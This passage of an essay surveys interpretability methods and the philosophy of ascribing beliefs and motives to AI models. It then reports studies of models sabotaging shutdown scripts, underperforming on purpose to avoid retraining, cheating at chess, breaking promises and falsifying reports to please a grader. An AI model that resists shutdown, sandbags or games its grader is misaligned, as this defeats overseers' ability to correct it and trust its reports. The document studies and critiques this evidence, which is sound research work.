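Another popular method, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple model to the results. In an example that Broniatowski reproduces, LIME highlighted the snow behind a husky that an image classifier had mistaken for a wolf. The simple model is only an approximation, and Páez notes in *Axe the X in XAI* that the answer can change when someone repeats the sampling. The snow is still a good candidate cause, which an engineer can test by replacing it with grass and running the classifier again.

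### Reading what is inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations, such as whether the customer is angry. If it works on new conversations, the activations contain information about anger, but the chatbot may not have used that information when it decided on the refund. In the earlier experiment on causal access, a probe could easily read the pattern for the expert's answer, but the pattern had little effect.

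A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a large dictionary of patterns, without anyone specifying what to find, and breaking each activation down into a few of them. A person or another model then names each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it most. These names are interpretations, even when the patterns are real. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not anyone can understand the patterns, and that a name may describe only something that usually accompanies what the pattern does.

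Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce whole descriptions instead of names. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a process with four steps:

1. The researchers take an activation from the model they want to study.
2. A modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes a short description of the activation.
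3. A second modified copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation from it.
4. Training adjusts both copies so that the reconstructed activation comes closer to the original.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the fraction is 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

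A description can score well on this measure without being readable or true. The researchers kept the descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, and by penalising the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. They also checked whether the descriptions had turned into a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

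The descriptions still contain invented claims. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", though nothing like it appeared there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training so that a description had to fit a range of possible activations rather than just one. This slowed the growth of invented claims in three families of open models.

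A claim about what the model was doing with a text is much harder to check than a claim about the text itself, which anyone can check by reading it. Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction doesn't help. They imagine a description that ties the activation to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the part about the words alone. If someone replaced the other part with a false claim, such as that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed activation.

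A description can identify the right thing even if some of its details are wrong. If a dinner host mentions "the woman in the wet coat who cycled here", everyone at the table can know which guest the host means, even if she came by bus. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from a similar tool that fits this point. The tool's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

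Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer a partial answer, because they also tested a description by intervening. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that the model was going to rhyme it with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, a house and cheese, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

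The change in the poem is evidence that something at the line break influenced the rhyme. The description helped the researchers find this influence but is not the source of the evidence. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. Used this way, the descriptions are a good source of candidate causes. In one test, an automated auditor had to find a motivation that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it.

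### Changing what is inside

In activation patching, an engineer runs a model on two prompts that lead to different answers. The engineer then copies some activations from one run into the other and measures how much the answer changes.

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to refund a jacket she bought 10 days ago. The engineer measures how strongly the model leans towards approval by subtracting its raw score for "refuse" from its raw score for "approve", and gets 4. She then changes "10 days" to "60 days", and the difference falls to 0. Finally, she runs the 60-day prompt again, but gives one component the activations it had in the 10-day run. The difference rises to 3. The share recovered is

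(3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.75, or 75%.

She has shown that, for these two prompts, restoring this component's activations is enough to bring back three quarters of the lean towards approval. She has not shown that the model needs the component. To test that, she can put the component's 60-day activations into the 10-day run. If the difference drops only from 4 to 3, other parts of the network are doing much the same job, as Billy's rock would have done if Suzy had missed. The recovered shares of several components can also add up to more than 100%.

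The 75% figure also depends on the scale. A raw difference of 4 means the model favours "approve" by odds of about 55 to 1, and a difference of 3 means about 20 to 1. As probabilities, the three runs come to 98%, 50% and 95%, so the share recovered in the same experiment is 94%. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, cites earlier work showing that the conclusions people draw from patching depend on the measure and on how they alter the prompt.

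The result also depends on what the engineer puts in place of the original activations. Yavuz gave a small model ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and selected 12 neurons (single units of the network) that seemed important. Setting them to zero reduced the model's lean towards the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with their values on other questions, almost nothing changed, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on these neurons to answer, but they weren't the source of its facts about capitals. The zeroing test alone could have suggested that they were.

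In a more convincing experiment, researchers predict what the new answer will be. Šekrst and Geld describe one where Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A diagram of the model's internal patterns suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Damage to the network could easily have led to a wrong answer, but it was unlikely to produce the capital of California.

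Even this experiment is limited, because the researchers found the patterns in a substitute model that they had trained to imitate the original and built with parts they could read. The test is fair because they saw the effect in the original model's answer, but Šekrst and Geld note that the patterns still belong to the substitute.

### When several circuits fit

A list of patterns doesn't show how they combine to produce an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that researchers study circuits to find this out. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carry out a task together. Researchers usually look for one circuit per task and, when they find one, call it the mechanism.

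Yavuz's second experiment suggests caution about how much of such a group a model needs. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, had tested a model that answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", whereas removing 18 random neurons made little difference. Yavuz ran a similar test on three smaller models with two-step questions, such as naming the villain in the story of a certain hero. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model favour the first-step answer, such as Simba, over the right one. Changing random neurons never had this effect.

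Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. So although changing the 12 neurons changed the answer, not all 12 were necessary. Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less confident" after seeing some of the results.

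Part of the effect also came from simple disruption, since copying in values from an unrelated two-step question moved the models most of the way towards changing their answers.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for rival circuits. Their main task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found one circuit in the language model GPT-2 that could do this, then searched again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections.

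| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections in the model | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy with everything else switched off | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appear in either. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid way for the model to do the task rather than the only way.

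The last row of the table complicates this conclusion. The model without circuit A still contains 93% of circuit B, yet it chooses between the two names with about chance accuracy. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes with B when A is missing. Either way, B's ability to do the task alone doesn't show that B was doing it in the intact model. A search among some 32,500 connections may also find combinations that could do the task but that the model doesn't normally use.

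The same problem appears in a network small enough for researchers to check exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly. When they interpreted each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, they found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit consistent with its activations, or more than 45,000 in total. Larger networks had even more, while networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer.

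Whether it matters that more than one circuit can fit equally well depends on what the account is for. An engineer who wants fewer wrong refunds can use any account that lets her predict and change the chatbot's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. But if she reports that the chatbot refused a refund because a circuit checks the purchase date, she is claiming to know the cause. If another circuit fits equally well and checks the price, she has only an interpretation, even though she tested the circuit she found.

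### Whether accounts added afterwards explain anything

Some critics think that accounts of a finished model don't explain its outputs. In 2022 the philosopher Boris Babic compared them to a court clerk's story about a judge. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, the judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the clerk says it was because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. The clerk's reason fits the decision, but other reasons would fit it too. Babic made the same complaint about LIME, and suggested that people should trust AI systems as they trust medicines, on the basis of proper testing rather than a description of the mechanism.

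This is a good objection to any account that rests only on fit, but it is weaker against one that someone has tested. The clerk can't send the same prisoner back to the same judge in a blue shirt, but an engineer can do the equivalent with a model as often as she likes.

Páez objects on different grounds to the view of Erasmus and colleagues that a list of every weight would explain a network's output. He argues that nobody can understand how the inputs relate to so many numbers. He adds that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would give equally accurate predictions. He also regards talk of causes inside a network as only an analogy, since the process is mathematical.

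The point about verification seems mistaken for anyone who has the weights. An engineer can open the file and read the settings this model has, even if others might have worked just as well. The point is fair for a model that runs on another company's servers. Changing a stored number changes what the computer prints, which is enough to make the number a cause on Woodward's account of causation. Páez himself thinks such an account would suit machine learning better than the ones Erasmus and colleagues chose.

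Páez has a stronger argument about the list of weights. If the list counts as an explanation, then every output of every open model already has one, and the engineer still doesn't know what to fix. The list is a complete record, but it doesn't identify a cause. Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" and would judge an account by what people can do with it, such as working out what would have happened under different conditions or repairing the system.

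Páez also quotes Rudin's remark that "Explanations must be wrong." Rudin reasons that a second model which matched the original perfectly would be the original, so any simpler one must differ from it somewhere. This is true of a second model meant to stand in for the whole of the first, but it doesn't apply to a claim about one cause. For example, "The battery was flat" can be entirely true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the car.

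Rudin's alternative is to build models that people can read from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with language models by giving them far fewer connections than usual. The researchers found small circuits for simple tasks and spent about a day interpreting each one. One circuit tracked nested brackets by averaging a signal over the whole text, so they expected extra text to cause errors. It did, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations of how a network works inside have passed a test like that, but the tasks were much simpler than deciding on a refund.

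*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an approximate account can be justified if its users state its limits and test it against evidence. Oh compares models with human experts, who often make good decisions and then give reasons that don't match how they made them. We trust these experts because of their record, so the comparison supports trusting a model's predictions but not the account that comes with them. A patient can reasonably trust a doctor's diagnosis while doubting her explanation of how she reached it.

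The part of Oh's argument about testing is more persuasive. It also excludes much current practice, since Oh cites a 2024 finding that many popular methods did no better than assigning importance to inputs at random. Oh limits the defence to models that make scientific predictions, not those that generate text.

The results of these methods are hard to test because researchers usually have no correct answer to compare them with. Schuster and Boge suggest checking whether different methods agree, but they warn that the methods may agree and all be wrong. For example, if three attribution tools all use a five-year-old account as their baseline, their agreement doesn't show whether that was the right comparison. They therefore want each method to give consistent results on closely related cases before anyone counts its agreement with the others.

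Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that a correct answer exists and that the field has mostly failed to look for it. Karimi sorts methods by whether they ask what explains the data, how a model turns inputs into outputs, or why it made a particular decision. Karimi argues that these are all questions about causes, and that someone with the true causal model of the relevant system could answer them all. In the fraud example, the engineer would need one causal model to explain why the request scored 0.9 and another to explain why new customers commit fraud, if they do.

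This fits the definitions used here and explains much of the confusion over attribution scores. The engineer already has the true causal model of the network's inside, because she has every weight and operation. Karimi accepts that this model has far too many parts for anyone to follow, and wants researchers to group them into larger units that people can understand. But Méloux and colleagues, who also had every weight of their tiny network, found thousands of incompatible ways to group its parts. The engineer can be sure that restoring one component's activations recovered 75% of the lean towards approval. If she adds that this component "checks the purchase date", she is interpreting, and she needs to test that interpretation with other changes that should affect only a date-checker.

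## Attributing beliefs and motives to a model

A woman says good morning to her neighbour, and he walks past without answering. She may conclude that he dislikes her, or that he didn't hear. Both causes fit what she saw, but only dislike would give him a reason for his silence. She will treat him differently depending on which she believes.

Many accounts of AI failures name a motive or a belief. A chatbot "wanted to please the customer", or an agent took a risk because "it believed the test was fake". A log records only what the model wrote and did, so such a claim is an interpretation until someone tests it. Some philosophers have held that motives aren't causes, in which case testing one as a cause would make no sense.

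### Reasons and causes

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) thought that the natural sciences mainly look for causes and laws, while history, law and the other human sciences mainly try to understand what people's actions mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), he wrote in 1894 that we explain "through purely intellectual processes" but understand with all the powers of the mind together. A person can understand a snub, for example, because she has felt like snubbing people herself. Dilthey did not rule out causal explanation in the human sciences. He came to think that looking inward was not enough, and that people understand even themselves through what they have said and done.

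German writers call this kind of understanding *Verstehen*. The sociologist Max Weber made it a method of social science, but wanted to combine it with the search for causes. Someone watching a man chop wood can see what he is doing, but not whether he is doing it for wages, for his own fire or for exercise. Weber held that even a motive that makes complete sense is only a plausible hypothesis until the observer checks it against what happens.

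Weber's advice suits AI models better than Dilthey's. An engineer who reads "I must not let them find out" in a chain of thought knows how a person who wrote that would feel. But the model learned to produce such sentences from text that people wrote, and she would have the same sense of understanding whether or not anything like fear produced this sentence.

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person's reason for acting is also a cause of the act. Many philosophers at the time disagreed. They thought a causal explanation shows that an event follows from a law, as when the behaviour of gases under pressure explains why a kettle whistles, whereas a reason shows how an act fits into a pattern of rational behaviour. Davidson took a reason to be a belief paired with a desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. For example, someone flips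 a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will turn it on.

Davidson's main argument is that people can have several reasons for an act and yet act on only one. Suppose the neighbour heard the greeting, but he dislikes the woman and is late for a train. Either would be a reason to walk on. If he walked on because of the train, Davidson thought, that reason is singled out only by having caused him to do so. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, this argument made the causal view dominant again. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that Davidson's side must also say that some reasons motivate people more strongly than others, and that his opponents can say this too without calling reasons causes. This weakens the argument as a proof, but the causal view still has an advantage for an investigator, who can use it to work out what to change.

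Suppose a shop tests its chatbot by having a staff member pose as a customer and ask for a £900 refund without a receipt. The chatbot pays, and its chain of thought includes the words "this looks staged". An engineer reports that it paid because it believed no real customer or money was involved. On Davidson's view, she is claiming both that the chatbot had this belief and that the belief, together with some aim such as finishing the conversation, caused the payment. The chain of thought is evidence mainly for the belief. To test whether the belief caused the payment, she replays the conversation 100 times unchanged and 100 times with the details that look staged, such as the name "Test User 3", replaced by ordinary ones. If the chatbot pays 40 times in the original version and 5 times in the altered one, her causal claim has passed a serious test. If the counts are 40 and 38, the chatbot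 may well have "believed" that no real customer or money was involved, but the belief didn't cause the payment.

Davidson also pointed out that one act can have several true descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. The woman who flips the switch also alerts a prowler without meaning to. Similarly, an agent that deletes a large log file may free disk space and disable the company's monitoring. An incident report that the agent "disabled the monitoring" would be true whether or not the agent was trying to do so.

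### Working out what someone believes

Davidson also asked how anyone could work out a stranger's beliefs from behaviour alone. An interpreter who doesn't know the stranger's language can't tell what his words mean without knowing what he believes, and can't tell what he believes without knowing what his words mean. Davidson's solution was to begin by assuming the stranger is mostly rational and mostly right about his surroundings. If he makes the same sound whenever a rabbit appears, the interpreter supposes the sound is about rabbits, then revises that guess as she hears more. More than one overall account of his beliefs and meanings will always fit the evidence. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but the pattern is the same.

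A model usually writes in a language we know, but it may not be consistent enough for this method. *Why did my model do that?*, a post about diagnosing models' motives, describes an experiment in which Kimi K2 Thinking played a number-guessing game and read the file that contained the answer. When researchers continued the conversation and asked whether this was legitimate, the model said yes 80% of the time. When they showed it the same transcript as an outside observer, it never said yes. One reader doubted that there was any fixed fact about its motive. But people also judge themselves more leniently than they judge others, and we don't conclude that they have no motives. Still, the gap is a good reason not to decide what a model believes by asking it only once.

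The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we can ascribe beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour we can predict by doing so. He called this taking the intentional stance. We assume that the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer does better to assume that it wants to protect its queen than to trace its circuits. Dennett held that if this strategy works reliably across many situations, the thing really does have those beliefs, even if they don't correspond to any separate part inside it.

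| Approach | What would make "it believed the test was fake" true | What the claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dilthey's understanding | The payment makes sense as the act of someone with that belief | Little that an engineer could check |
| Davidson on reasons | The belief, with some aim, caused the payment | Changing the belief changes how often the chatbot pays |
| Davidson on interpretation | The belief belongs to a coherent account of all that the chatbot writes and does | Its other words and acts fit too, so it does not go on to warn the finance team about a real loss |
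| Dennett's intentional stance | Ascribing the belief reliably predicts what the chatbot does | In new tests, it takes more risks when the details look staged |

Every approach except Dilthey's gives an engineer something to check, usually by changing the situation. These approaches differ over what she should say if the predictions succeed but nobody can find the belief inside the network. Dennett would still say the model has the belief.

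### Models that avoided being shut down

In July 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. Its researchers gave models simple maths problems and, partway through, a message warning that the computer would soon shut down. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, for example by rewriting the shutdown script. The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, but three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script. One of them, codex-mini, did so in 47% of runs even when the instruction continued "even if you have not completed the task".

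The models may have been trying to survive, trying to finish the problems, or unsure which instruction took priority. To test for survival, Palisade added a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again" after a shutdown. Resistance rose substantially in every model tested, though Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the unlikely story as fiction. The models' own reasons were little help, because some said they had ignored the user's shutdown instruction to follow the developer's instructions, which took priority, but they resisted more often when Palisade moved the shutdown instruction into the developer's message.

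In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the cause was ambiguous instructions. They ran five versions of a similar test, 1,000 times each.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
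| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately requested the next problem. Submitting answers early or saving work counted as a failure to comply, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

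If the model had a strong drive to survive, we would expect it to resist in the last two rows of the table, but it never did. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%. Google DeepMind accepts that the result can't exclude a weak preference for survival that a clear order overrides. It's also uncertain whether the model took the threat seriously. In 89% of the runs where Gemini had been warned but did not comply, its chain of thought included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A model that suspected this might ignore the threat even if it wanted to survive.

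The evidence for ambiguity is better for Gemini than for OpenAI's models. Palisade's clearest instruction was that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", and OpenAI's models often disabled the script anyway. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found that they worked less well than their own, which they took as further evidence that models are sensitive to wording. But an instruction that any human reader would understand does not seem ambiguous. A trained tendency to finish tasks would account for both these runs and Gemini's. Palisade's researchers also said, in the discussion below their post, that a survival drive was mostly not a good explanation, so the two groups disagree less than a reader would expect from their titles.

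Some of the remaining disagreement is about future models. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. In the commenter's view, a model that notices this has followed a worrying line of reasoning even if it obeys a clear order, and may follow it further as models improve. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment gave no real evidence of such a tendency.

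Later results vary by model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which an instruction to comply cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. It adds that most of the results for the other twelve models might well be evidence against widespread resistance. So a correct account of one model's motives may not apply to another model.

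### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, reviews studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and compares them with earlier research that went wrong. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to apes, and many believed that the apes were using real language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically recorded a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was a repetitive plea for an orange, which he might have produced by making signs more or less at random until somebody gave him the orange.

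Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research has relied on anecdotes, often lacked controls and clear theories, and described its results in terms that the evidence doesn't support. One well-known anecdote is that GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve a test designed to keep bots out. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study also defined "hack" to include unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones.

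They also suggest a control for the shutdown experiments. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another dessert is better. If it wavers between desserts as often as it wavers between maths and shutdown, the threat of shutdown has not affected the wavering and only makes the result sound more frightening. This would be a useful test of motive, but an agent that wavers over whether to let people stop it is a problem whatever the cause.

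Some of the researchers whose studies were criticised agree that measuring how likely a behaviour is requires controls, but say a single example can still show that safety training has failed to prevent something. They also defend using words such as "believe". Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something the deceiver believes is false, they argue, so studying deception requires ascribing beliefs.

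Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without having a gangster's desires. Their critics reply that customers deal with the character, so it makes sense to describe what the character believes and wants. The critics seem right where harm is concerned, because an agent playing a thief can move real money if it is connected to a bank account. But a motive inferred from one staged scenario may be a poor guide to how the model will behave in another, just as an actor's performance in one play is a poor guide to the next.

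Animal researchers have also made the opposite error. Asterisk's *Are we smart enough to know how smart AIs are?* describes how scientists who feared anthropomorphism long avoided explaining animal behaviour in terms of beliefs, until later work found complex cognition in crows, octopuses and honey bees. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro describes a "mimicry trap", in which people concede that a performance is impressive but dismiss it as imitation. One of his examples is the eighteenth-century reception of the Black poet Phillis Wheatley. We can't determine from these histories whether a particular model schemes. Terrace settled the question about Nim by recording what the trainers did, and a study of a model needs a similar check.

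### Changing the situation

A small change in the instructions can undermine a claim about motive. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya describe a test in which DeepSeek R1 learned that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, its developers would train the skill out of it instead of deploying it. R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, as if it were protecting itself. Its chain of thought suggested a different motive, because R1 kept quoting the sentence "We want to determine whether you can be deployed" and concluded that the user wanted a low score. The researchers then tried two sets of changes, both of which removed this sentence, and low scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2% of runs, close to R1's ordinary error rate.

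Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion entirely explained the low scores. But one version also told models to ignore the passage about consequences, and the other moved the passage into a list of past changes at the bottom of the file. A model that was protecting itself might have reacted less to the passage in either version. *Why did my model do that?* acknowledges that it is generally hard to know what an altered prompt changes, and recommends using several methods whose errors are unlikely to coincide. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, takes the same approach because researchers have no independent record of a model's motives to check against. It uses chains of thought to form hypotheses, then tests them by changing the environment.

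The UK AI Security Institute has done this on a much larger scale. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of 11 test environments across 23 models. Six of the features, such as whether humans were monitoring the model, were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date of the scenario and instructions to consult people. Strategic features accounted for about half of the changes in unsanctioned behaviour, though a different choice of features might have given a different share.

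The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that a conflict between the model's goals and its operators' goals multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. It says the results partly reflect genuine misalignment in these scenarios, but that nobody yet knows why the conflict has this effect. The models may be pursuing their own goals, or the conflict may just make a forbidden action more noticeable.

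### Setting the grader against the developer

One commenter on Palisade's post suggested that the models behave as if they were still in training, with a hidden grader scoring them. He rewrote the prompt so that a model would earn points by allowing the shutdown. With this prompt, adding the "never run again" warning made no noticeable difference, as we would expect if the models cared about points rather than survival.

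OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, developed a more direct test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. As in the earlier example of the loops, the researchers set the grader's supposed wishes against another authority's, so that rival motives predict different acts. The test has four steps:

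1. They generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and count how often each one shows the first behaviour.
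4. They subtract the second copy's rate from the first copy's. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

An early trial without the conflict gave misleading results. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but the results could be misleading. In one such test, a model recognised that the choice between grader and users was a test. It chose the users because it expected graders to reward that, so it appeared loyal to the users while trying to please a grader.

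To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

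They then tested versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish the job only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the job finished | Gap |
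|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late version valued honesty, it should have kept its promise in both conditions. If it only wanted to finish the job, it should have broken its promise in both. If it put the leadership first, the two rates would be reversed. Following the grader is the only one of these simple motives that predicts what happened. The researchers usually compare odds rather than percentages, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one.

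The researchers' blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a similar result in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. In coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader tended to grow during training, while their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of this trend varied by task. None of these results directly measures the version of o3 that OpenAI released, which had also gone through safety training.

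Since the researchers changed the documents and the behaviour followed, they can use the documents to explain the difference between the two copies. Saying that the documents worked by changing a belief takes some interpretation. Earlier research supports that interpretation, because it found that models apply facts learned this way to related tasks and defend them when questioned. But on some of the tasks here, the models seldom recalled the new facts. The documents may also have had side effects. Both sets made the early version break its promise less often, perhaps because so much of their text was about honesty.

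The test also doesn't show why a model would want a grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake or for some other purpose, such as avoiding retraining, and either motive would produce the gaps in the table. The two motives should lead to different behavior once a model believes that its grader can no longer affect anything else it cares about, because only a model that values approval for its own sake would still try to earn it. Højmark and colleagues did not test this, but documents describing a powerless grader would be one way to do so.

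## Two failures investigated in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed inquiry into a failure of their own models. OpenAI investigated a harmless verbal habit and could settle much of the matter by counting words. Anthropic investigated why Claude models had broken into real companies' systems, and its answer depended far more on what the models had believed.

### OpenAI's goblins

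After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI staff checked its verbal habits. They found that it used "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. This did not seem alarming at the time. References to these creatures increased further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

Most of the mentions of goblins came from the optional "Nerdy" personality, which worked partly through a system prompt with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but either the system prompt or the training behind the personality could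 have produced goblins in Nerdy conversations, and the count can't separate their effects.

The evidence about the training comes from the audit mentioned earlier, which found that the Nerdy reward tended to favour creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward may have favoured playful writing in general, which often included goblins, but training on it would still have made goblins more common.

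In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less. Retiring the personality didn't change the model's training. Based on the earlier counts, mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if Nerdy users had started getting ordinary responses. The fall therefore supports the claim that the personality produced most of the goblins, but it doesn't test whether the reward had taught the model to mention them.

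Mentions of goblins in other conversations had also increased during training, in nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a loop that could have spread them. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers as examples in later training, and the model learns the habit again. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

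| Link in the account | What backs it |
|---|---|
| The Nerdy setting produced most of the goblins | Counts, and a fall after OpenAI removed the setting |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Measured scores for outputs on the same tasks |
| The reward taught the model to use them | Inferred from the scores and from the rise during training |
| The habit spread to other conversations | Inferred from the matching rise without the Nerdy prompt |
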